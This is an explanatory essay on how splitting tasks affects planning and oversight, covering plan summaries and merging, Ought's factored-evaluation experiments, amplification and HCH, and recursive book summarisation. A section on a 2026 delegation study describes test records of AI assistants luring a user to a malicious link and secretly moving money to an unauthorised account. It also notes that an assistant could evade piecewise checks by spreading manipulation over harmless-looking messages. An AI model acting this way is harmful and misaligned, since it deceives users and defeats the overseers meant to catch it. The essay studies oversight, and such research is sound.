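If approving a plan from its outline isn't safe, one solution is to add more information to the outline. In *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination*, Clement, Durfee and Barrett (2007) attach to each broad task a summary of everything it could need or change under any choice of methods. They mark a condition "must" if it applies whatever the planner chooses and "may" if it depends on the choice. They also record whether the condition applies at the start, at the end, throughout or only at some point,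 and they give ranges for money, power and other quantities.

For the conference, the venue costs $5,000 to $8,000 and the speakers cost $4,000 to $7,000, so the total is between $9,000 and $15,000. A committee with $15,000 can approve both tasks and let the organisers choose freely. With less than $9,000, it can reject the whole job without looking at the details. With $10,000, some combinations fit the budget and others don't, so the committee has to look at the details or limit the organisers' choices.

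Clement and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a Mars rover that can take any of three routes between two points. Its peak power use is 4 to 6 watts, depending on the route. With 3 watts available, no route works. With 4 watts, the rover has to choose a route that stays within that limit, and with 6 watts, every route works.

Giving each organiser a fixed share of the budget in advance can narrow the choices. Limits of $6,000 for the venue and $4,000 for the speakers allow both combinations that fit. A limit of $5,000 each would needlessly rule out the hotel, so whoever sets the limits needs to know something about the venue and speaker options.

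Clement and colleagues also describe a factory with three managers. One makes a part on two machines, one services the machines, and one moves stock. The summaries of their overall plans show that the plans will succeed if servicing comes first, production second and moving stock last. Each manager can then fill in the details in any way, but only one works at a time. If they want to work at the same time, the summaries show that this might succeed for some choices of detail and not for others. The managers then exchange summaries of smaller tasks and look for a safe schedule at that level.

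Summaries lose some information because they don't record which conditions go together. The production manager makes a part called G on machine M1 or M2, then always uses M2 to turn G into the final part. The plan therefore needs M2 either way, but the summary says only that it "may" need M2. Keeping track of such combinations would amount to solving the planning problem itself, so Clement and colleagues accept the loss. The missing information can make planners look for a solution that doesn't exist, but it doesn't make them approve a conflict, since the summary still lists every possible need.

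That guarantee depends on deriving the summaries from the detailed methods. Clement and colleagues note that the hand-picked conditions in some earlier planners could reveal only some of the conflicts. *More than a Name*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, examines planning systems in which people declare preconditions and effects for a broad task, along with rules that tie the declaration to the task's methods. Such rules matter to an overseer because an approval based on the venue team's declared range of $5,000 to $8,000 may be wrong if the team also has a method that costs $9,000.

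Summaries can save an enormous amount of search if planners can settle the job at a high level, if the summaries get shorter toward the top of the hierarchy, or if some choices of method cause fewer conflicts than others. Clement and colleagues say that summaries only add work if none of these is true.

### Merging plans that different people made

Another repair is to let everyone plan alone and deal with the interactions afterwards. *Merging Separately Generated Plans with Restricted Interactions* (Yang, Nau and Hendler, 1992) allows four kinds of interaction. An action in one plan may have to come before an action in another, two actions may have to happen at the same time, two plans may have to share a single action, or one action that uses fewer resources may be able to replace several.

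If each subtask has only one plan, a program can quickly check whether the plans can be combined. The time this takes grows at most with the cube of the number of actions. The program draws an arrow from each action to any action that must come later and looks for a loop. Suppose the venue organiser plans to sign the contract and then announce the date, while the speakers' organiser plans to confirm the speakers and then send out the list of names. The speakers won't confirm without a date, and the hotel won't sign without the list. Each plan makes sense alone, but the arrows form a loop, so the plans can't be combined.

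Checking whether plans fit together is harder if each team submits several. Ten teams with three plans each give 59,049 possible selections, and Yang and colleagues proved that deciding whether any selection fits together is NP-hard. Finding the optimal way to merge plans is NP-hard even with one plan per team, but it becomes easy with further restrictions on which actions can merge.

A checker who picks the best plan for each part can also miss the best plan for the whole. Yang and colleagues use the example of John, who needs bread and milk. The bakery and the dairy are each a mile from his home and 1.5 miles from each other, and a grocery store that sells both is 1.25 miles from his home. If John needed only bread, the bakery would be the better choice, because the round trip is 2 miles instead of 2.5. The same is true of the dairy if he needed only milk. But combining the bakery and dairy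 trips takes 3.5 miles, while combining the two grocery trips takes 2.5, even though a checker looking at each item separately would have rejected the grocery store both times.

The worst case may be rare in practice. Yang and colleagues tested their method on plans for drilling holes in metal, with up to three plans per hole. For 18 holes, there were about 250 million partial combinations on average, and their search found the cheapest plan after examining only about 250. They had chosen the holes to make the problem harder than a typical real design would.

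For an overseer, the weak point is the list of interactions. The program checks the plans against a list supplied to it, and Yang and colleagues assume that someone who knows the field can draw up that list. If nobody mentions that the hotel wants the names before it signs, the program finds no loop and approves the merged plan. The four kinds of interaction also leave out some common problems, such as going over budget. Reordering payments cannot bring a total of $11,500 down to $10,000, though merging actions could if one group booking for the venue and the speakers' rooms saved $1,500.

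When merging fails, a planner can try to repair the result. In *Plan merging by reuse for multi-agent planning* (Luis, Fernández and Borrajo, 2019), separate agents plan for their own goals, and the system then merges their plans. If the merged plan is invalid, the system can plan again, reusing the agents' work. This saves effort if most of the merged plan is sound, but someone still has to check the whole plan to know that it needs repair.

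### Measuring how tightly the parts depend on each other

Before splitting a job, it would help to know how much trouble the interactions will cause. In *From One to Many*, Brafman and Domshlak measure this for agents who plan together. They prove an upper limit on planning time that grows exponentially with only two quantities. One describes how the agents depend on each other. The other is the largest number of actions that any one agent has to coordinate with others, in the plan that keeps this number lowest. Adding agents or lengthening their private plans has a much milder effect, as long as both quantities stay small.

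The first quantity is the tree-width of a graph that has a point for each agent and a line between any two agents whose actions can affect each other. Tree-width measures how far the graph is from being a tree. If ten conference teams each deal only with the venue team, the graph is a star, with tree-width 1. If all ten spend from one account, every team can affect every other, and the tree-width is 9.

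The difference matters because the agents must choose commitments that agree along every line. For k agents with at most D options each and a tree-width of w, a standard method takes roughly k × D^(w+1) steps. With ten teams and five options each, that is 250 steps for the star and about 98 million for the shared account. Giving each team its own fixed budget removes the lines that the account created.

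The society could instead appoint a treasurer who approves every payment. The drawing becomes a star again, with the treasurer in the middle, but the second quantity goes up. If each of the ten teams makes one request, the treasurer has to coordinate ten yes-or-no decisions, which have 1,024 possible combinations.

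## Experiments in which each person judges one fragment

A planning program starts with a description of what every action needs and changes, but people who judge an argument have no such description, so it is hard to predict how much they will miss if they see only a fragment. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tried to find out through experiments on factored cognition. The participants stood in for the AI assistants that would do the work in schemes such as amplification.

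### Ten minutes each

The relay experiments of late 2018 used puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. Each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then left the code and notes for someone new. By Ought's count, players spent 281 turns, or about 47 hours, on 40 puzzles and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, so might have solved most of the 40 in the same total time.

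The longest chain had 41 players. They made good progress, but one line of the code was wrong. No player found the error in their ten minutes, so the later players kept building on it.

The organisers concluded very little from this. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so it is hard to attribute the failures to splitting the work. Players also tended to need several turns before they stopped rushing ahead and started setting up the work for the next person. Tidying the notes, writing tests for finished pieces, and keeping a list of next steps seemed to help. All three make the work easier to hand over between turns, but Ought did not think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies work best.

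In a separate series, groups of seven to ten people answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, by splitting them into trees of subquestions. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Ought found that a question one person answers in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few in their one-hour sessions.

### From splitting the work to splitting the judging

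In March 2019, Ought switched from asking people to produce answers in pieces to asking them to judge answers in pieces. According to its *What we do and why* (2019), checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and producing answers in pieces had required extremely large trees for any interesting task.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about an album review and which was trying to mislead. The judge could read at most 650 characters, which was never the whole review, and could ask the experts up to six questions. Each question went to another judge, who had to choose between an honest and a misleading answer.

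These trees grew very large too. One ran for more than two months without reaching an answer, although 22 people worked through 195 assignments on its 42 subquestions. For the next experiment, the researchers used short arguments that experts built in advance.

### Claim trees about film reviews

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by William Saunders and colleagues at Ought, describes an experiment with film reviews from Roger Ebert's website. An expert read a whole review and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure the claim was true or at least 90% sure it was false. Either way, the expert then built a claim tree to support it, with a few subclaims under the root claim and quotes from the review under each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals,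 which could only be quotes.

Each judge saw one step of the tree, without the review or the other steps. Some judges saw the root claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was given those quotes. Both groups also saw the rebuttals to their step. At least four people judged each step. The method treated a claim as only as strong as its weakest step, so it classed the root claim as false if the judges found any step too weak.

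Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had enough judgments. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The full trees contained 207 steps, about four each. Other judges saw either a shallower version, with quotes directly under the root claim, or the root claim alone. The three versions produced 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the root claim were guessing, and when forced to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly.

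The results below use the settings that worked best for each version. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts. The first two columns cover all 51 trees.

| | Root claim alone | Root claim and quotes | Full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
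| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The precision of 0.91 comes from only 11 accepted claims. One more false acceptance would have lowered it to 0.83. The researchers also chose the settings after seeing the data. For full trees, they passed a step if the 1st percentile of its judgments was above 23%. With seven or eight judges, the 1st percentile is almost the lowest judgment, so one very doubtful judge could cause the whole claim to be rejected. If they had used the median and required 75%, precision would have been 0.60 and recall 0.25. Accepting every claim would give a precision of 0.49.

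Ought could not show that full trees did better than shallow ones, even though some judges of full trees had more text to base their decisions on. Its own employees, who knew the experiment's purpose, wrote the claims and picked ones that suited a tree of this size. Claims that need longer chains of inference might well have been harder.

### When the rest of the review cancels a quote

To study the mistakes, the researchers used a less extreme setting, in which a step passed if the 25th percentile of its judgments was above 50%. The method then accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones, so it was wrong about 21 of the 49.

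One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the critic called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Someone who read only these quotes could reasonably picture teenagers, but the critic meant that the activists were immature adults. Other details in the review make this clear, such as the fact that one of them is a college graduate.

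Ought describes such cases with two probabilities. Let S be the claim, q the quote and t the full text of the review. Then:

- P(S | q) > 0.6, so the quote makes the claim more likely than not.
- P(S | q, t) < 0.1, so the claim is almost certainly false given the whole review.

A judge who sees only q and answers "more than 60%" has answered the question on the screen correctly. Adding more judges doesn't help, because careful judges shown only q would all pass the step. The interface is at fault because it leaves out the text that cancels the quote. This failure resembles clobbering, except that the conflicting text was there from the start and the judge never saw it.

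The rebuttals were supposed to supply the missing text, but a rebuttal quote could hold only about 200 characters, while a review could run to 5,000. Suppose a quote makes a false claim seem 80% likely to be true (odds of 4 to 1), and six separate hints in the review each halve those odds. All six hints together reduce the odds to 1 to 16, or about 6%. A rebuttal that quotes only one hint reduces them to 2 to 1, or 67%, and the step still passes. If one sentence in the review were enough to offset the misleading quote, the second expert could have quoted it.

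Some true claims failed for the opposite reason, because their support was spread across a whole passage. In one film review, the critic spends a paragraph on the small humiliations that Ruth, a decent woman, suffers until she snaps. No single sentence is strong evidence that the critic likes the film, though the paragraph as a whole is positive. An expert who has to support "the reviewer likes this film" with a few short quotes will struggle, and the judges will reasonably mark the step as weak.

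### Careless judges and badly built trees

Many of the errors had more ordinary causes. The table counts the wrong verdicts each cause contributed to, and one verdict can appear in several rows.

| Cause | False claims accepted (of 9) | True claims rejected (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or figurative evidence that was hard to rebut | 3 | |
| Indirect evidence that was hard to fit into a small tree | | 6 |
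| Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 | |
| A single step was too complex | 8 | |
| Experts made mistakes in the tree or the rebuttals | 2 | 8 |
| The root claim was not clearly true or false | 3 | 5 |

The first two rows cover the interaction failures. All three false claims in the first row also appear in other rows, as do five of the six true claims in the second. These trees therefore cannot show how often careful judges of well-built arguments would go wrong because of text they could not see.

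A missing piece of evidence can be mistaken for an interaction failure. In one tree, the root claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. There was no subclaim that the politics was what the reviewer wanted to spread, and in fact it was the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges of this step saw all the subclaims, so they could have spotted the gap. The second expert couldn't point it out, because no quote from a review can show that an argument is missing something.

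Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and for most steps their average was above 50% even when the claim was false. Adding more judges would average out their random differences, but not their shared tendency to believe what they read. This tendency probably explains why the best setting gave so much weight to the most skeptical judge.

Ought suggested, but had not yet tried, letting the second expert make claims as well as quote. In the case of the activists, the expert could then have written "these people are adults" and listed several hints underneath, and other judges could have checked whether the hints supported the claim. This would condense text scattered across the review into a claim that fits in one fragment, but it depends on the second expert noticing the problem. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, announced the results of the experiments in *Update on Ought's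 experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). Wei Dai later commented there that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked whether further experiments had followed.

### Checkers that can see everything

Fact-checking software that splits a text into single claims has a similar weakness. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) describes MontageLie, a test for such software. A language model rewrote summaries of television episodes and books so that each claim stayed correct but the story as a whole was wrong, which leaves a checker who takes the claims one at a time no reason to reject any of them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the research it covers that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split into small pieces, and describes the evidence on whether splitting helps as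 mixed.

A checker that sees all the evidence can still miss a false claim if it fails to combine that evidence. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested AI models on false scientific claims whose most prominent part was true. A model could detect the false part only by combining several pieces of evidence, such as two trends in a chart. All eight commercial models rejected these claims less often than ordinary false ones. On charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87% of the ordinary false claims but only 61% of the partly true ones, while GPT-5.4 rejected 93% and 88%.

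The researchers then gave the models a list of the relevant facts, which made no consistent difference. Explaining how the facts fitted together helped much more. When told to list a claim's parts before judging them, Gemini became stricter or more lenient, depending on the accompanying instruction, but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Listing the parts is easy, and Liu and colleagues trace the errors to the step that follows.

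### A question that disappears when an AI splits the task

Ought's experts knew which claim they were trying to support. An AI system that splits a question into subtasks can stop addressing the question entirely, as happened in a 2026 experiment on delegation in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them, and gave its confidence in each answer. If its confidence was below 80%, as it was for about one subtask in five, a participant had to answer that subtask too. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one.

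The results cover 59 participants, none of them recruited as experts, and 122 test questions on which the model had been least confident. Delegation got 36 right, compared with 43 for people working alone and 46 for the model alone. But the results differed enormously between kinds of question:

| Questions | Number | People alone | Model alone | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by an AI assistant | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
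| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| All others | 93 | 28 | 28 | 35 |

The deception questions came from three collections, with seven, six and four test questions. Each question required judging from a record of an AI assistant at work whether its behaviour was suspicious. In one, a tutor was trying to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all 14 confidently and sent none to a person. None of the subtasks in either case addressed whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

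The third collection, in which assistants argued for false answers to factual questions, came closer. There the model did check the false claim, but asked people about sources and other possible motives, not about deception.

Getting all 17 wrong is worse than guessing, since each question had a yes-or-no answer. About a third of the records in the three collections were innocent, so even a system that always answered "no" would probably have got a few right. The most likely explanation is that many of the final answers were not about suspicious behaviour, and that delegation failed before anyone's ability to spot deception was tested.

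Unlike Ought's judges, participants in this experiment could see the original question as well as the subtasks. Someone who noticed the malicious link could have mentioned it in the optional feedback on a gardening subtask, but no subtask required this. The model's confidence could not show where it needed help either. On the deception questions in the full collections, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found that the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

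The science failures are harder to interpret. The one success was a chemistry problem whose steps followed one another. The other eleven required several constraints to hold at once, such as a molecule's symmetry and its measured spectrum. Some went wrong even though the model answered every subtask confidently, and the final step could not catch the error. But the researchers attribute the science failures mainly to gaps in the participants' knowledge, and expect experts to do better. The comparison with people working alone may also be unfair, because the correct option always came first in the science questions and participants chose the first option unusually often.

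On the other questions, delegation did best when the subtasks were independent. It answered 11 of 20 questions that required looking up and combining separate facts, compared with nine for people alone and six for the model. It also answered 10 of 16 questions about long stories correctly, compared with six for people alone, but the model did just as well without splitting the questions. On some logic puzzles, GPT-5-mini turned each person's statement into a formula but left out the step of finding an answer that fits all the formulas together.

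The researchers suggest requiring every list of subtasks to include the step that decides the final answer. For deception, they propose either asking about each part of a conversation separately or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. They have not tested either idea. Asking about each part would restore the missing question, but an assistant could still evade this check by spreading its manipulation over many messages that each look harmless. A person who reads the whole conversation has some chance of noticing the pattern.

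## Amplification through a tree of subquestions

Amplification would replace Ought's participants with AI assistants. It is meant to train an assistant on questions whose answers nobody can check directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the scheme using one operation, Amp(M), in which a person answers a question with help from a model M. Developers train M to imitate the answers that Amp(M) produces, give the person the improved model, and repeat.

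In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, one round works like this:

1. A person gets a question and asks the assistant a subquestion that might help.
2. After reading the answer, they ask another, up to a fixed number.
3. They write an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the assistant to give that answer straight away, without the subquestions.

The assistant's answers are random at first, so the person can answer only the questions they can manage alone. Once the assistant has learned to answer those, the person can use them as subquestions of slightly harder ones, which the assistant then learns to answer too.

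One of the test problems uses a table that maps each of 64 items to one of the same 64 items. The question is which item you reach from a given starting item after some number of steps, such as 40. The person asks which item you reach after 20 steps, and then which item you reach from there after another 20. The second subquestion depends entirely on the answer to the first, but that answer is a single item, so it can be passed on without losing information.

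On this and four similar problems, amplification learned almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. It used about twice as much computation per question. But a hand-written program took the person's place, so Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

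Errors can also build up from one level to the next. If the assistant is right 99% of the time and the person needs two right answers, the person is right about 98% of the time. If the assistant learns to match that and nothing corrects the errors, repeating this five times brings accuracy down to about 73%. A quick check of the assistant's answers before they are used helps. When the program looked for the shortest route through a network, it tested whether the assistant's suggested next stop was adjacent to the current one. If not, it returned a question mark instead of building on the mistake.

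### HCH and the factored cognition hypothesis

The idealised limit of amplification is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without limit. If the assistant imitated perfectly, each round would make it answer like a tree one level deeper. With two subquestions per person, a tree with ten levels contains 1,023 people, and one with 100 levels contains about 10³⁰. Nobody runs the large tree, because the assistant learns only the answers the tree would give.

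The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can do any task by repeatedly dividing it until one person can do each piece in a short time. Applied to HCH, the hypothesis is that HCH answers every question correctly. Some defenders of amplification need only the weaker claim that a large enough team of non-experts can match an expert.

In a 2018 talk, Ought pointed out that such a tree can carry out any algorithm, given enough people. If it fails, it is because people with perhaps 15 minutes each could not work out which algorithm to run. Ought's example of a hard case was a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches that page has solved many easier problems and picked up concepts and habits along the way. People in the tree lack this background, so they would have to write it down and pass it around, and Ought did not know exactly how they could do that.

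### What questions and answers leave out

Suppose someone wants a cheap weekend in Lisbon, and the person at the top of the tree asks for the cheapest flight on Friday and the cheapest hotel room that night. The answers are $90 and $60, and both are correct. But the flight lands at 11:40 p.m. and the hotel stops admitting guests at 10 p.m. Each copy of the assistant saw the relevant time, but its question was about price, so neither answer mentioned the time. The person at the top adds up the prices and recommends a trip on which the traveler will arrive too late to check in.

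Context is also lost on the way down, because a subquestion contains only what its asker thought to include. If the traveller can't climb stairs and the person at the top forgets to say so, a hotel without a lift looks fine to everyone below. The risk grows with depth, since every asker has to pass the fact on.

Asking the subquestions in sequence fixes some of this. Someone who knows when the flight lands can ask for the cheapest hotel that admits guests at midnight. This takes longer, since the two searches can no longer run at once. Ought's design also allows clarifying questions and messages that contain pointers to larger objects, so an answer of "$90" could include a link to the full booking page. But someone still has to open the link and see why the arrival time matters.

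The person can be more thorough by asking whether each pair of answers conflicts. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and checking every group of three adds 120 questions. Alternatively, the person can show each copy the other answers and ask it to revise its own. In a tree with ten subquestions per person and three levels of subquestions, one pass takes 1,000 questions at the bottom level. If everyone who asks subquestions makes two passes, the bottom level takes 8,000 questions, because the second pass adds a factor of two at each of the three levels.

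Training removes most of that extra computation. Once the assistant can imitate the whole tree below it in one step, adding a second pass only raises the number of calls from ten to 20. But the overseer then has no written record of the lower levels to check when two answers conflict.

### OpenAI's book summaries

The main example of people training a model this way on a real task is now historical. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model could read only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, while the books averaged over 100,000 words.

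A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left, usually after three rounds of merging. For context, the program also showed the model as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. People wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate. Later they chose the better of two summaries it had written, and their choices gave it a reward to learn from. Wu and colleagues describe this as a form of amplification in which the way of splitting the task is fixed in advance.

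Splitting the task saved a lot of labour. Reading a book took over 12 hours on average and summarising it took another hour, together more than 50 times as long as doing one piece of the task. But people judged each summary only against the text the model had been given for that piece. Above the bottom level, that text consisted of other summaries, so a summary that faithfully repeated their errors still deserved the highest rating.

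In the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than the ones people wrote. Ratings for whole books were significantly lower than ratings for any of the separate pieces, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating up the tree.

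Some errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A person checking the summary against the same passage could easily have made the same mistake.

Other errors appeared when the model combined the pieces. In a summary of the novel *In an Instant* that scored 2 out of 7, a character called Mo dies in a crash but appears at a wedding two paragraphs later. Raters also complained that the model confused characters and listed events without conveying the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir did not mention that he was president.

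Wu and colleagues expected that some themes would disappear even if every summary were good. If resentment between two characters builds through small details, each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, so whoever writes the final summary never learns of the resentment. Mystery novels pose a related problem because a detail may not turn out to matter until 200 pages later.

One repair was to send the reader's question down the tree with each passage, so that the model could pick out relevant details. In a small test, the researchers found a correct answer in the final summary for 29 of 100 questions, up from ten. But this meant rerunning the whole tree for every question. They also considered letting people consult the original text when summaries were confusing or contradictory, which might have caught some of the accumulated errors. They decided against it because GPT-3 could read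 so little text and because it would have complicated the work.

Later work supports giving the merging step more text. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) found that adding supporting passages from the source generally made merged summaries more faithful, though it also lengthened the model's inputs.

### Reading in parts or reading the whole

Models can now read a whole novel at once, so researchers can measure what is lost when a book is split into parts. But a summary written from the full text isn't a perfect standard. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries of 25 famous books that models wrote from the full text with summaries they wrote from memory. The summaries from the full text were usually better, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, the summaries from memory were better in many tests.

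Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate three sources of loss. The share of the ideal score that a split system keeps is

ρ = ρ(task) × ρ(merging) × ρ(model).

The first factor, ρ(task), is the share of the score that would remain if every worker and the merging step did as well as the split allows. The second is the share left after the actual merging step, and the third is the share left after the workers' actual mistakes. If the split alone loses half the score, ρ(task) is 0.5, and even perfect models can't raise the total above half. Reading the whole text avoids that loss, but models make more mistakes as texts get longer.

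With 128,000-token texts and models from 2024, splitting the text matched or beat the best whole-text reading on five of six kinds of task, including summaries and questions about stories. It failed when the model had to identify a character whose name was missing from a script, because the clues were spread over the whole text. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens brought mixed, mostly small benefits.

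The merging step can find the right answer only if the workers return the information it needs. Suppose two workers split a list to find its second smallest number. One has 1, 8 and 9, and the other has 2, 5 and 7. If each returns the second smallest number in its own part, the merging step gets 8 and 5, and the right answer, 2, is lost. If each returns its two smallest numbers, the merging step can easily find the answer. In the system that Xu and colleagues built, a planning model made this kind of change to the workers' instructions.

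Splitting a text into pieces can lower a model's score even when the text is short. *ChunkRank* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions that need facts from more than one place. The model scored 55.1 when it read the whole document and 34.6 when it read the document in pieces. The documents averaged about 1,300 tokens, and the researchers had cut them up to test this weakness, so the result doesn't show that reading the whole document is generally better. On two other sets of questions, reading in pieces scored one or two points higher.

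*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets the model decide how to split the text. The top-level model sees only basic information about the text, such as its length and opening words. It writes code that cuts up the text, sends pieces to other models and stores their answers for further work. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per task, with GPT-5 as the top-level model and a smaller version of it handling the pieces.

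| | Whole text | Code only | One level of calls | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG | 44 ($0.14) | 36 ($0.37) | 56 ($0.43) | 58 ($0.51) |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58 ($0.33) | 76 ($0.39) |

In OOLONG, the model must sort the entries of a long list by meaning and combine the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries, so the parts interact about as much as they can. Splitting the list still worked far better than reading it whole, probably because the interaction follows a simple rule. Once the smaller models have labelled the entries, a few lines of code can compare all the pairs. The clues in the script task don't follow a simple rule like this. Both tests are also small, with 50 tasks in OOLONG and 20 in OOLONG-Pairs.

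Adding more levels of calls is not always worthwhile. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated some of these experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports redundant calls, badly formatted answers, long delays and a huge increase in token use.

Training can improve how a model splits tasks. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. When the model read whole texts, it often did better in training but improved less on the long versions than when it could split the text and call copies of itself. With splitting, the skill carried over because each call still looked like something the model could already do. But the researchers rewarded the model on benchmark tasks with known answers. Amplification is meant for questions nobody has the answer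 to, so nobody could tell from the score that a way of splitting had lost something.

### What makes something a true subproblem

Rafael Harth's essay series *Factored Cognition* uses the length of the solution to distinguish a true subproblem from a stretch of work on a larger problem. That length includes everything about the solution that matters for the larger problem. An hour of thought about a chess position produces many half-formed ideas that are hard to pass on, but the answer to how good one particular move is may be as short as "that move is terrible". A good way to split a problem therefore hides a lot of complexity behind short solutions, much as a programming team can ignore most of a large system if it knows how its own part connects to the rest.

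By this measure, "$90" doesn't fully solve the flight question, since the arrival time matters too. A short answer may mean that the subproblem is a good one or that the answer omits something, and the recipient can't always tell which.

A commenter tested the idea on the task of comparing two long strings of bits, f(a) and f(b), position by position. Asking for each string separately seems natural, but both solutions are long. Harth replied that one person could compare the first halves and another the second halves, so that each returns a result half as long. That satisfies his measure, but both people may have to do much of the same work to produce their halves. The commenter preferred to judge a split by the total work needed to solve the problem that way, which seems more useful to an overseer with limited resources.

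Harth also gives a formal model, in which an explanation of a statement s is a list of statements s₁, …, sₙ and the claim that together they imply s. Each statement can have its own explanation, which gives a tree, and a person must be able to verify the statements at the bottom. In the Lisbon example, s₁ is the price of the flight, s₂ is the price of the room, and s is "this trip works for $150". Both prices are right, so the mistake is in the claim that they imply s. Someone who checks only s₁ and s₂ separately never examines that claim.

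For HCH to work, a good tree of subquestions must exist and the people in it must find it. Harth doubts that they would, because people often learn how to divide a subject well only after thinking about it for a long time, and members of the tree start afresh with every question. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, is less convinced, because a tree with 10³⁰ members could try many more ways of splitting a problem than any person could.

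### The dispute over amplification

Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of an assistant should be easier to organise than a team of people. The copies don't have to be efficient, because if ten of them do even 10% better than one, the assistant has something better to imitate. They can also work one after another on tasks that are hard to do in parallel. And since developers train every copy only to solve the problem it receives, there are no office politics. Christiano and colleagues concede that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole, but they reply that the assistant learns only the final answers, so it can find its own, more holistic method.

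In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work, and that anyone who has worked at a company should know this. He accepts that some problems split well, and gives assembly lines as an example. But using amplification to align AI would mean splitting a great many problems, and missing something crucial when splitting just one of them would be enough to ruin the result.

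Wentworth's everyday example is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business wants, the lawyer knows the law, and both are honest. He still expects a worse contract than an owner with legal training would write, because so much of what each knows never reaches the other. He also cited Ought's relay experiment.

Wei Dai replied that lessons from companies may not carry over. Most economic theories of why organisations are inefficient depend on employees having different interests. Employees are also expensive, whereas amplification could add coordinators very cheaply. Dai was sceptical of HCH himself, but he thought Wentworth was too confident and had not explained why shared aims and almost free labour would still not be enough.

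Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing. Another participant described a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The residents trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules about what they could do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home. This ended most of the negotiation without changing anyone's motives, because each resident could tell from the price how much a risk mattered to the others.

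The book summaries support Wentworth here. GPT-3 mistakenly reported a dance as a proposal because it had not seen the rest of the chapter, and it gained nothing from the error. Dai's point about cheap labour is harder to dismiss, since such labour could ask far more follow-up questions than any company could otherwise afford. But someone still has to think of the right question to find an interaction that nobody expects.

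Shah added that every member of the tree would be the same model, so developers could work out a careful procedure once and use it everywhere. The procedure could require every answer to list its conditions, which would have revealed the problem with the late flight. Wentworth thought this was a good argument and wanted researchers to test such procedures on people.

Christiano and colleagues also disagree with Wentworth about what the success of human organisations proves. They point out that organisations often do much better than individuals. Wentworth responds that a hundred people have a hundred times as many hours as one person. To support the case for amplification, organisations would have to succeed without any one person doing, or understanding, a large share of the work.

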